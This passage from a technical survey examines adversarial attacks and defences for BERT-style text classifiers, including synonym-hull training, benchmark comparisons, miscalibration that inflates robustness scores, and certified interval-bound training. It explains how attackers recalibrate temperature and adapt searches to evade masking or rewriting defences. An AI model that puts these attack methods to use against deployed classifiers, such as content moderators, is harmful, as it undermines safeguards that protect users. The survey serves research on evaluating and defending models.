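where $v_j$ is the embedding of choice $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight. Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), searches for the weights that raise the loss. It obtains them by applying softmax to unrestricted numbers, so the search can follow the gradient freely without ever leaving the hull and needs no projection.

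Suppose the word is "good", with embedding (2, 0), and its two synonyms are "decent" at (0, 2) and "fine" at (2, 2). Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the point

$$0.5\,(2,0)+0.3\,(0,2)+0.2\,(2,2) = (1.4,\;1.0)$$

The triangle has an area of 2. The smallest axis-aligned box around it, the shape Jia and colleagues use for their interval-bound guarantees, has an area of 4 and includes the corner (0, 0), which might be close to a word with another meaning. A ball centred on "good" needs a radius of 2.83 to reach "decent", so its area is about 25. The differences are much larger in hundreds of dimensions.

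Most of the triangle still matches no word. The point (1.4, 1.0) is a blend of three words, and no attacker can type a blend. ASCC therefore subtracts a penalty from the quantity that the search maximises. The penalty is the average over the text's words of the entropy of the weights, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ (unrelated to PGD's step size):

$$\mathcal H(w_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij}\log w_{ij}$$

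Entropy is highest when the weights are equal and zero when one word has all the weight. The blend above has an entropy of 1.03. Weights of 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02 give the point (0.08, 1.96), almost exactly "decent", with an entropy of 0.20. Dong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, so in a 100-word text each word's entropy is multiplied by 0.1. If the loss is 1.50 at the blend and 1.45 near "decent", subtracting the weighted entropy gives about 1.40 and 1.43. The search therefore selects the point near "decent", although the blend has the higher loss.

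The penalty helped most against PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet's synonyms. For a convolutional network on IMDB, it raised accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7% and clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2%. Accuracy under the genetic attack rose less, from 75.1% to 78.2%.

Using the hull made a larger difference. Under the genetic attack on IMDB, a recurrent network scored 1.0% with ordinary training, 20.1% with perturbations from a ball and 79.0% with ASCC. Training with random combinations of synonyms did 46 points worse than ASCC. Much of the benefit seems to come from the embeddings. A point in the hull is a combination of the synonyms' own vectors, so training adjusts all of them together, whereas a perturbation from a ball is only added to a word's vector. When Dong and colleagues froze the resulting embeddings in a new network and trained the rest normally, the network still scored 73.4%.

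Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2020, also trains inside the synonym hull. It draws the starting weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of positive numbers that add up to one, and then adjusts them adversarially. Dong and colleagues object that a starting point close to one word can become a blend of words during adjustment, whereas ASCC's penalty applies throughout. When classifying, DNE also randomly perturbs many copies of the text and combines the results.

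### Real words and contrastive training

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2021) uses real words instead of blends of word vectors, with an attack fast enough to run during training. The attack uses gradients to pick the most influential word and BERT to generate likely replacements. It discards replacements too far from the original word in an embedding space, then picks the one that moves the vector for the whole text furthest in the harmful direction. The attack processes many texts in parallel, so BERT can train on new adversarial texts in every batch.

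Meng and colleagues also used the attack before the classifier had seen any labels. Contrastive training teaches a network to give similar vectors to two versions of the same text, called a "positive pair", and dissimilar vectors to different texts. The second version is often a mild paraphrase, but Meng and colleagues used an adversarial edit chosen to move the two vectors apart, so the network had to learn to bring them back together.

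On AG News, TextFooler succeeded against 87.6% of correctly classified texts after ordinary training and 80.7% after contrastive training. Adversarial training alone cut the rate to 25.1%, and combining the two methods cut it to 23.5%. On IMDB, the corresponding rates were 99.0%, 87.8%, 75.3% and 74.4%. Contrastive training is useful mainly where labels are scarce, because adding it to adversarial training lowers the attack success rate by only a point or two. Clean accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of ordinary training on all four datasets.

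The large drop on AG News may have an explanation other than better training. Meng and colleagues filtered replacements with the same embedding space that supplies TextFooler's synonyms, so the classifier had already trained on many of the swaps used in the test.

### The 2021 benchmark

Results like these are hard to compare because each paper chose its own attacks and limits. Li and colleagues gave every defence the same base model, BERT, and the same attackers, whom they restricted in four ways:

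- The altered text had to have a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.
- Each word had at most 50 candidate replacements.
- The attacker could change at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, whose reviews are nearly five times as long.
- The number of queries could not exceed 50 times the number of words.

Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. They loosened the limits on candidate replacements and changed words until further loosening barely lowered BERT's accuracy. Defenders could not see the attackers' synonym lists. For methods that combine several perturbed copies of a text, Li and colleagues averaged the logits instead of counting votes, because votes hide the small changes in score that these attacks follow.

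| Defence | AG News: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Augmentation | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| PGD | 94.7% | 24.8% | 39.4% | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| DNE | 93.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
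| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

FreeLB++ is Li and colleagues' own variant of FreeLB. It had the highest accuracy under attack in every test except BERT-Attack on AG News, where six of the other ten defences beat it, including plain FreeLB.

FreeLB++ makes two small changes to FreeLB. It drops the projection that keeps the perturbation's length within $\varepsilon$, and it takes more steps, apparently 30 on AG News and 10 on IMDB. Each step adds at most $\alpha$ to the perturbation's length, so $t$ steps add at most $t\alpha$. The number of steps therefore limits the perturbation instead of $\varepsilon$.

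In a separate comparison on AG News, Li and colleagues changed only the radius. With PGD, accuracy under TextFooler was 21.8% at the usual radius of 0.01, 43.6% at 0.1 and 45.2% at 1, where the projection no longer had any effect. With FreeLB, it rose from 30.5% to 45.8%. They suggest that a small radius exposes the network to too little of the surrounding space for it to withstand a strong attack. This fits the earlier point about distances, since a ball that stops short of the nearest synonym doesn't include the points the attack will use. Robustness also depended on the number of steps. It peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD without projection, then fell, probably because the perturbed embeddings no longer resembled the original text.

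Results from the same comparison cast doubt on its ranking. PGD scores 24.8% under TextFooler in the main table, but increasing only the radius raised this above 45%. Li and colleagues tuned FreeLB++ carefully but ran most of the other methods with the settings from their original papers, so part of FreeLB++'s lead may come from tuning. FreeLB++ also requires a lot of computation, because its 30 steps mean 30 forward and backward passes per update. The results are from 2021 and cover one model, and Wang and Lin measured lower scores for these methods in their 2025 benchmark.

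### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training for images can lower clean accuracy (accuracy on unedited inputs) by 10 to 15 percentage points. In early results on text, Miyato's method, FreeLB and FreeLB++ all improved clean accuracy, but the synonym-hull methods lower it. When Dong and colleagues applied ASCC to BERT on IMDB, accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4% to 70.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 77.5%.

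In the September 2025 preprint *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues argue that the embedding methods seemed to preserve clean accuracy only because their perturbations were so small. They trained BERT with PGD and FreeLB on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. As they increased the step size, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell, and with the largest steps training failed to converge. In their main comparison, PGD raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 8.1% to 13.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.3% to 89.1%. FreeLB kept clean accuracy at 92.2% but reached only 10.0% under attack.

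They explain the difference with an approximation. If each step $\delta_t$ equals $\alpha$ times the gradient, it raises the loss by about the squared length of the step divided by $\alpha$. Adding up $k$ steps gives

$$L(x+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_k) \approx L(x) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2$$

PGD thus minimises roughly the clean loss plus a term for the perturbations. FreeLB averages the loss over all the points along the perturbation's path, so later steps count for less. With three steps, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which total 2, whereas PGD gives each step full weight, for a total of 3. FreeLB therefore emphasises clean accuracy relatively more. The approximation ignores the projection and assumes tiny steps, so it is least reliable for large perturbations, where the trade-off is most visible.

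The proposed method learns how much weight to give each step. On SST-2, it improved accuracy under TextFooler attack by 3.1 points for PGD and 5.7 for FreeLB, while clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. On IMDB and AG News, it slightly improved PGD's accuracy under TextFooler but slightly reduced FreeLB's. The best accuracy under attack on SST-2 without attacked texts in the training data was 18.5%, so the method only slightly changes the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, and BERT remains easy to fool.

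Text length may explain some of the apparent conflict between the 2021 and 2025 results, though neither group tested this. Li and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy in 2021 on articles averaging 44 words and reviews averaging 208, while the clearest losses in 2025 were on sentences averaging 17 words. The limit on a perturbation applies to the whole text, so each word's embedding can shift further in a short text. For perturbations of the same total size, the typical shift per word is about three and a half times larger in a 17-word sentence than in a 200-word review.

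### Should the defender know the attacker's synonyms?

ASCC and DNE train on a list of synonyms, and their original tests let the attacker choose from the same list. Li and colleagues object that a defender can't control which words an attacker uses, so they built the attackers' lists from the embedding space that pushes antonyms apart and the defenders' from GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings. When they repeated some of the AG News tests with a shared list, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 28.7% to 44.9% for DNE and from 28.2% to 39.0% for ASCC. A good part of the robustness in the original papers therefore came from training on the attacker's list.

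It can be reasonable for the attack and the defence to share a word list, because every defence has to assume some perturbation set. A shared list tests whether training works for the edits it was meant to cover, while separate lists test whether the result carries over to other edits. The 2021 test with separate lists was also rather harsh, because the defenders' list came from GloVe, which puts words with similar contexts close together, including many antonyms. Their list was therefore worse as well as different. A real defender could use the better embeddings, which are public.

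The reply is not an adequate defense of the hull methods in this comparison, because FreeLB++ scored 51.5% on the same test without any list. A precisely shaped region helps only if it contains the attacker's words, and a large ball may contain them by chance.

Augmenting the training data with adversarial examples can also expose the model to the attacker's replacement words. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues added texts made with TextFooler to the SST-2 training data, the accuracy of their version of PGD under TextFooler rose from 16.1% to 52.5%. They attribute the jump to leaked information about the replacement words, and warn that testing with a different attack may not remove the advantage, because many attacks draw on the same word lists.

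## Apparent robustness caused by miscalibrated confidence

A classifier's robustness score can rise because the attack's search breaks down, even though the classifier is as easy to fool as before. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that this happens when a classifier has extremely high or extremely low confidence in all its predictions.

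A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when it gives its top class a probability of 0.9, it should be right about 90% of the time. Attacks such as TextFooler depend on this probability because they keep the edits that lower it. A badly calibrated classifier can give nearly the same probability for every text, so changes in the probability no longer indicate which edits to keep.

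### How extreme confidence hides the signal

The temperature $T$ is a number that divides the logits before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With logits $l_1,\dots,l_C$ for $C$ classes, the probability of class $c$ is

$$P(c \mid x; T) = \frac{\exp(l_c/T)}{\sum_{i}\exp(l_i/T)}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the logits and makes the classifier more confident, while one above 1 does the opposite. Neither changes the order of the logits, so the predicted label stays the same.

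Suppose a two-class classifier correctly labels a review as positive with a logit gap of 3, and swapping one word cuts the gap to 2. At temperature 1, the confidence falls from 0.953 to 0.881, so the attack keeps the swap and searches for another. At temperature 0.1, the gaps become 30 and 20, and the two confidences differ by only about two parts in a billion. The 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use can't represent a difference that small so close to 1, so the software returns exactly 1 both times. The attack therefore measures no drop in confidence, even though the swap brought the review just as close to the wrong label as it did at temperature 1.

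When a model is overconfident, TextFooler has little information for ranking the words. Raina and colleagues compared its rankings for an ordinary model and an overconfident copy of the same model. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged only 0.29. A bad ranking makes the attack much less effective, as Jin and colleagues found when they made TextFooler pick words at random.

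Attacks that use gradients have the same problem, because the gradient of a probability shrinks to almost zero as the probability approaches 1. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described similar failures in image classification in 2018, under the name "obfuscated gradients".

Extreme underconfidence hinders the attack less. At a temperature of 100,000, the confidences in the example are 0.5000075 and 0.5000050, which still differ in the later decimal places until rounding removes the difference. Raina and colleagues rescaled DeBERTa's logits in both directions and attacked the model with TextFooler on Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of one-sentence film reviews that Jin and colleagues had also used. Accuracy under attack was 17.8% for the original model, 21.0% for an underconfident copy and 54.4% for an overconfident one, although all three assign the same label to any given text.

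### Gradient normalisation and a false gain

Training can produce this overconfidence by accident. Raina and colleagues noticed it when they adapted an image method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), to text. DDi combines the gradients from several perturbations of each input to find an update that lowers the worst-case loss. It also normalises the parameter gradient, rescaling it to length 1 at every update. The resulting model had an average confidence of 99.97%. When Raina and colleagues replaced normalisation with clipping, which only shortens gradients above a certain length, the average fell to 97.2%, about the same as after ordinary training.

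They don't explain why normalisation has this effect. One likely reason is that the gradient is small on batches the network already classifies well. Normalisation scales it back up, so the logits keep moving apart long after the predicted labels are right.

They then added gradient normalisation to other training methods and attacked each model twice, before and after correcting its temperature. The figures are averages for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes:

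| Training | Clean accuracy | Average confidence | Under TextFooler | Under TextFooler, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 97.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary, with normalisation | 88.6% | 99.96% | 47.2% | 18.8% |
| PGD | 88.2% | 97.6% | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| PGD, with normalisation | 88.6% | 99.96% | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| DDi | 87.9% | 99.97% | 56.5% | 18.4% |

PGD with normalisation more than triples the model's measured robustness before calibration, but after calibration it does no better than the undefended model. Plain PGD, which trains on perturbed embeddings, gains about two points, and calibration does not change this gain. The same is true of FreeLB and of training data augmented with attacked texts. The false gain therefore came from normalisation, not from adversarial training itself.

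The results for ASCC, which trains inside the hull of each word's synonyms, are harder to interpret. With normalisation, its score fell from 54.3% to 15.1% after calibration. However, the calibrated scores match those of ASCC without normalisation to two decimal places under all four attacks. Two separately trained sets of models are unlikely to agree that closely, so one set of results may have been used for both.

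An apparent gain can also be partly real. When Raina and colleagues increased DDi's PGD steps from three to seven, its accuracy under PWWS, the WordNet synonym attack, was 40.1% before calibration and 31.2% after. The undefended model scored 20.4%, so about half of the apparent gain was real.

Both BERT and RoBERTa showed inflated scores before calibration. The size of the effect varied more between datasets than between the two models. On AG News, DDi scored 88.1% under TextFooler, compared with 31.6% for the undefended model, but on a set of tweets labelled by emotion the figures were 9.9% and 5.8%.

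### Two ways to restore the signal

The simpler correction is temperature calibration. The attacker takes a set of ordinary labelled texts and finds the temperature that gives their correct labels the highest overall probability:

$$T_a = \arg\min_{T}\sum_i -\log P(y_i \mid x_i; T)$$

For example, suppose a model labels nine out of ten texts correctly and has a logit gap of 30 on every one, including the one it gets wrong. That error contributes about 30 to the sum. A temperature of 13.7 reduces every gap to 2.2, which gives a confidence of 0.9, equal to the model's accuracy. The sum falls to about 3.3. Raina and colleagues found the best temperature by gradient descent, with at most 5,000 steps.

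The attacker then runs TextFooler on the rescaled copy and submits the resulting texts to the original model. Rescaling never changes a label, so every text that fools the copy also fools the original. With two classes, the attack should choose the same words at any temperature that avoids rounding, because a smaller gap between the two logits always means lower confidence. This explains why the deliberately overconfident DeBERTa returned to exactly 17.8% after calibration.

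Adversarial temperature optimisation searches directly for the temperature that minimises accuracy under attack. The attacker picks a temperature, runs a complete attack on a validation set, records the accuracy and tries again at another temperature. Accuracy under attack is high at both temperature extremes and lowest in between, so a standard minimum-finding search needs only a few rounds. Raina and colleagues used DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack, for the search and then applied the chosen temperature to all four attacks.

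This optimisation method is much slower, since each round is a full attack, but it removed most of the apparent robustness that calibration left in the underconfident DeBERTa. That model scored 32.2% under DeepWordBug. Calibration lowered the score only to 31.5%, because gradient descent did not find the very small temperature required. Optimisation lowered it to 22.0%, close to the original model's 20.1%.

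Other corrections can increase the apparent robustness. Raina and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a calibration method with more adjustable parameters, to the underconfident model, and its accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.0% to 70.3%. An evaluator who tried only Platt scaling could have mistaken this increase for proof of robustness.

Reusing adversarial texts generated against a different model is also a weak check. DDi's accuracy was 52.5% on TextFooler texts that had fooled the ordinary DeBERTa, far above the 18.4% measured after calibration.

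How much of this robustness is an illusion depends partly on what the attacker can see. To calibrate the model, the attacker needs its logits, or probabilities precise enough to recover them. If a service rounds its probabilities to a few decimals, the attacker loses that information, and score-based attacks really are harder. But temperature has no effect on attacks that use only the predicted label, so overconfidence protects a classifier no better than hiding its scores would.

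### Training at high temperature

Raina and colleagues also looked for a way to use temperature that would still help after calibration. They divided the logits by a large temperature during training and removed the division afterwards. At a training temperature of 200, a network needs a logit gap of 600 to reach the confidence that a gap of 3 gives at temperature 1. Training therefore pushes the logits much further apart, and Raina and colleagues suggest that an attack has to move them further to change the label.

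This can't be the whole explanation. If a network multiplied all its logits by 200, each word swap would also have 200 times the effect, and the same attacks would succeed. Calibration removes this uniform scaling. Robustness really improves only if the gap between the logits grows relative to the effect of a swap.

High temperature may produce one by changing which texts the network learns from. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. With two classes and a gap $g$ in favour of the correct label, its slope with respect to $g$ has the size

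$$\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\,g/T}}$$

The factor $1/T$ is the same for every text, so gradient normalisation cancels it. At temperature 1, the remaining factor is 0.047 for a text that the network classifies correctly by a gap of 3 and 0.953 for one that it gets wrong by the same gap, so the network learns about 20 times more from the error. At temperature 200, the two values are nearly equal, at 0.496 and 0.504, so the network keeps widening the margin on texts that it already classifies correctly. This account is only plausible, since Raina and colleagues leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

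They combined a training temperature of 200 with gradient normalisation, which kept clean accuracy from falling as far. For DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, it was 87.6% with normalisation and 85.1% without, compared with 88.6% at temperature 1. Accuracy under attack was as follows:

| Attack | Temperature 1, calibrated | Temperature 200, not calibrated | Temperature 200, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
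| BAE | 32.4% | 38.9% | 35.8% |
| TextFooler | 18.8% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| PWWS | 21.4% | 61.0% | 31.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 21.1% | 67.2% | 35.2% |

Under TextFooler, calibration reduced an apparent 38-point gain to 8 points. Even the 8-point gain is uncertain, because the calibrated score had a standard deviation of 4.6 points across training runs. Still, the gain appeared under all four attacks, none of which was used in training. Combining high temperature with PGD, FreeLB, ASCC or augmentation gave scores of 24.6% to 27.4% under TextFooler, so these methods added almost nothing to high temperature alone.

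Other datasets gave mixed results. On AG News, a training temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%. When Raina and colleagues used only 10,000 of the training articles, the same temperature raised accuracy under attack from 32.3% to 38.3%, and they have no explanation for the reversal. On the tweets, a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under attack from 6.5% to 11.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 85.7%. The best temperature also differs between datasets. In paraphrase detection, a temperature of 10 helped but 50 hurt.

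### The 2025 benchmark

High-temperature training then did very well in Wang and Lin's benchmark. They used six datasets: two of single sentences from film reviews (SST-2 and MR), one on paraphrases (MRPC), one on whether one sentence follows from another (SciTail) and two on common-sense questions. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a larger text-embedding model, and attacked the full test sets, whereas many earlier papers used small samples.

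They compared seven existing defences. PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, a related method that perturbs embeddings token by token, are forms of adversarial training. The other four don't use perturbed inputs:

- Flooding-X keeps the training loss near a chosen level. If the loss falls below that level, training pushes it back up, which is meant to stop the network from becoming overconfident.
- Label smoothing replaces the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with softer ones, such as 0.9 and 0.1. With those targets, the loss is lowest at a logit gap of 2.2, so the network gains nothing from extreme confidence.
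- Adversarial label smoothing moves the spare probability to wherever it raises the loss most.
- Training-time temperature scaling (TTSO) is Raina and colleagues' method, here with a temperature of 10.

Wang and Lin added their own variant, TTSO++, which adjusts the temperature for each text:

$$T = T_{\text{base}} + \alpha H(p)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when the model is undecided. One sentence in the paper describes a lower temperature for uncertain predictions, but the formula and the later discussion both give them a higher one. With $T_{\text{base}} = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the temperature for a two-class task varies only between 10 and about 10.35.

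These are the results for BERT on SST-2. Wang and Lin measured the training times on RoBERTa, relative to ordinary training:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 6.6% | 28.1% | 1.0 |
| PGD | 92.6% | 8.7% | 34.3% | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 92.0% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 2.6 |
| TAVAT | 92.6% | 10.7% | 34.3% | 4.2 |
| Flooding-X | 89.8% | 11.6% | 30.4% | 1.2 |
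| Label smoothing | 91.8% | 12.3% | 39.2% | 1.1 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 91.2% | 15.5% | 39.4% | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 91.7% | 41.6% | 50.9% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 91.8% | 43.3% | 53.3% | 1.1 |

If these figures are right, a small change to the loss beats every form of adversarial training by more than 30 points under TextFooler, with a fraction of the compute. The lead was similar on MR and MRPC but smaller on SciTail, where BERT scored 44.5% without a defence and 54.5% with TTSO++. On the common-sense questions, plain TTSO gained only about one point.

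TTSO++ beat TTSO in all 24 comparisons on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, by 1.6 points on average. That is surprisingly consistent for a temperature change of at most a few per cent.

Wang and Lin describe no calibration before the attacks, in either the main text or the appendices, although they cite the illusion of robustness and credit TTSO with counteracting it. This omission is a problem because a network trained at temperature 10 and then run without it can have logit gaps up to about ten times larger than normal. This is close to the earlier example, where a temperature of 0.1 hid the effect of a word swap. Raina and colleagues always calibrated their high-temperature models before judging them, because the uncalibrated scores were about twice as high.

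The omission probably affects the defences unequally. In Raina and colleagues' tests, PGD and FreeLB showed no false gain in robustness unless training included gradient normalisation. Label smoothing lowers confidence, and underconfidence disrupted TextFooler only slightly on film reviews. The two winners' scores are therefore the most likely to fall after calibration.

The query counts don't show whether TTSO's robustness is real or only apparent. TextBugger needed 41 queries per text against the undefended BERT on SST-2 and 96 against TTSO. Wang and Lin treat the increase as a sign that the model is harder to attack, but a search with no signal to follow would also use more queries.

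### The same film reviews in both papers

MR and Rotten Tomatoes are the same dataset, with 8,530 training sentences and 1,066 test sentences in both papers. Both also include a training temperature of 10, so their scores under TextFooler can be set side by side:

| Model | 2024: temperature 1 | 2024: temperature 10, calibrated | 2025: no defence | 2025: temperature 10, no calibration described |
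|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 21.0% | 25.9% | 3.9% | 35.3% |
| RoBERTa | 17.0% | 22.0% | 6.8% | 42.4% |
| DeBERTa | 18.8% | 23.2% | 9.9% | 47.8% |

Raina and colleagues report gains of between 4 and 5 points, while Wang and Lin report gains of between 31 and 38. Calibration is the obvious candidate to explain the difference, but the set-ups differ in other ways. Raina and colleagues used gradient normalisation with high temperature, trained for five epochs (passes through the training data) and averaged three runs. Wang and Lin used a later version of DeBERTa, trained for four epochs and chose the learning rate by validation accuracy. They don't mention normalisation or report the spread between runs.

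These differences don't obviously explain why the undefended BERT scored 21.0% in one paper and 3.9% in the other. Its clean accuracy was nearly the same in both, and both papers used the default version of TextFooler from the TextAttack library. Because the undefended scores differ this much, the absolute scores are not comparable, and even the comparison of gains is rough.

If the real gain from temperature 10 were only as large as it was for Raina and colleagues, TTSO would score about 9% on Wang and Lin's BERT, 12% on their RoBERTa and 14% on their DeBERTa. Ordinary label smoothing scored 13.6%, 20.8% and 17.5% on the same models, so it would beat TTSO on all three. PGD, at 12.9%, would also beat TTSO on BERT. The benchmark's ranking should therefore count as provisional until someone repeats the attacks with calibrated models. This would take little work, since calibration fits one number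 per model and Wang and Lin have released their code.

### Defences published since

Calibration is a simple adaptive attack, meaning one that the attacker changes to suit the defence. A standard attack tests a defence only against an attacker who doesn't know it is there. An adaptive test should at least run the search against the complete system, which Hauser and colleagues did not do with their vote. The evaluator should also check that the search still gets a usable signal.

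*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for detecting hate speech, rumours and extremist posts. Meta's open language model LLaMA rewrites each post several times while keeping its meaning. Several detectors then score the original and every rewrite, and the system takes a weighted average of the scores. It initially gives less weight to detectors and rewrites whose scores vary a lot, and a small neural network then refines the weights. Training alternates between the detectors and this network, using attacked texts for both.

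Like Hauser and colleagues' random swaps, a rewrite will probably remove the exact words that fooled the detectors. For a single detector with equal weights, Chai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the chance of a correct label after $N$ rewrites:

$$P(\text{correct}) \ge 1 - \frac{\sigma_0^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation of a score and $\delta$ is the distance between the expected score and the decision threshold. With $\sigma_0 = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.2$, nine rewrites guarantee a correct label at least 77.5% of the time.

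The variance shrinks in this way only if the scores are uncorrelated, but one detector's scores for rewrites of the same post are likely to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the bound in this example is below zero no matter how many rewrites the system adds. The bound also requires the expected score to be on the correct side of the threshold. An attacker who can query the whole system would look for wording that still passes as harmless after it is rewritten, such as a euphemism that LLaMA preserves, and this would shift the expected score.

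Chai and colleagues report better accuracy under attack than earlier methods on all three kinds of content, including under attacks not used in training. Unfamiliar attacks are a harder test than familiar ones, but they are not necessarily adapted to the defence. In their outline of the experiments, they mention no attack that searches for ways around the rewriting step. Yet they define generalisability as performance under the worst of all possible text attacks, including those designed for their system.

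A defence can also correct the classifier's internal representation of a text. *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification* (Dang and Ma, 2026) models the embeddings of clean sentences with a normalising flow, a network that learns how probable each point in a space is. If a sentence's embedding is unusual, a second module moves it by the shortest path back to the region of clean sentences, and the classifier labels the corrected embedding.

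Dang and Ma report the best robustness so far on three datasets under several attacks, with clean accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. They don't state in the abstract whether they adapted the attacks. This matters because the correction, like overconfidence, could hide the signal that attacks use. If it moves many edits of a sentence to nearly the same point, the classifier's scores barely change between edits, and TextFooler can't use them to choose which words to swap. An adapted attack could search for edits whose embeddings stay within the clean region but on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. The flow would not correct these embeddings because they resemble clean ones.

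Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method, masking, in *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*. They insert mask tokens, which are placeholders for hidden words, into the training texts so that the classifier learns to classify texts that contain them. When the classifier is in use, the system replaces suspicious tokens in each text with masks. Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier defences on four datasets under four attacks, and describe the method as compatible with large language models. They too don't state in the abstract whether the attacks were adapted to the defence.

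TextFooler is unusually easy for a masking defence to counter, because it tends to insert rare words, and a system could catch many of them by their rarity alone. An attacker who knew about the masking could restrict the search to common synonyms that don't look suspicious, or try to make the system mask a word that the correct label depends on, such as "not".

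## Certified training with interval bounds

A defence that withstands an attack adapted to it may still fail against a better attack later. Certificates don't have this weakness, and certified training produces networks that are easier to certify. Jia and colleagues trained classifiers this way against synonym swaps, using interval bound propagation (IBP), which researchers had already used on images. IBP calculates a lower and an upper limit on the scores that the classifier could give to any of the edited texts, without searching through them. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied IBP to character and synonym swaps at about the same time.

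### A box around the synonyms

IBP works on continuous regions, so Jia and colleagues enclose the embeddings of each word and its listed synonyms in the smallest box whose sides are parallel to the axes. For the word at position $i$, whose list of allowed words is $S(x,i)$, the box runs in coordinate $j$ from $\ell_{ij}$ to $u_{ij}$:

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j$$

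where $\phi(w)$ is the embedding of the word $w$.

Suppose the list for "good" contains "good" at (2.5, 1) and "decent" at (2, 0). The box then runs from 2 to 2.5 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 1 in the second. It includes the corner (2, 1), where there is no word. A guarantee for the whole box also covers the words inside it, so the method is still sound, but the empty space makes the guarantee harder to obtain.

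The shape of the embedding space therefore matters a lot. Jia and colleagues pass each pre-trained embedding through a small trainable layer and draw the box around the result, so training can arrange synonyms to fit closely in a box. When they left out this layer or drew the boxes before it, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set, but the same kind of network reached over 70% with the layer in place.

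### Carrying the bounds through the network

The next step is to work out how far each number inside the network can move while the embeddings stay in their boxes. For a linear layer, which multiplies its inputs by weights $a$ and adds a bias $b$, the output lies between $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$, where

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a^{\top}(\ell + u) + b, \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|a|^{\top}(u - \ell)$$

Here $\mu$ is the output at the centre of the box, and $r$ is the furthest the output can move from there.

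For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), one applies the function to both ends of the interval. Some networks also multiply two uncertain numbers. The smallest and largest possible products occur at the ends of the two intervals, so one computes the four products of endpoints and keeps the smallest and the largest.

Suppose a classifier adds up one contribution per word and a bias of −0.3, and labels a text positive if the total is above zero. If the weights are 0.4 and −0.2, the box for "good" gives $\mu = 0.8$ and $r = 0.2$, so the word contributes between 0.6 and 1.0. If "film" contributes between −0.1 and 0.1, the score of "good film" is at least 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.2 and at most 1.0 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8. The lowest possible score is positive, which certifies the positive label for every combination of listed synonyms.

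The bound of 0.2 is already somewhat pessimistic. "Good" and "decent" both contribute exactly 0.8, so the true minimum is 0.4. The bound is lower because it comes from a corner of the box that contains no word.

### Training on the upper bound

Bounds on the score give bounds on the loss. In the example, the usual loss for a positive text is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$ at score $s$, so it can't exceed 0.60, its value at 0.2. Jia and colleagues train the network to lower this worst-case figure together with the ordinary loss:

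$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{z} \Big[(1-\kappa)\, f(z,\theta) + \kappa\, u^{\text{final}}(z,\theta)\Big]$$

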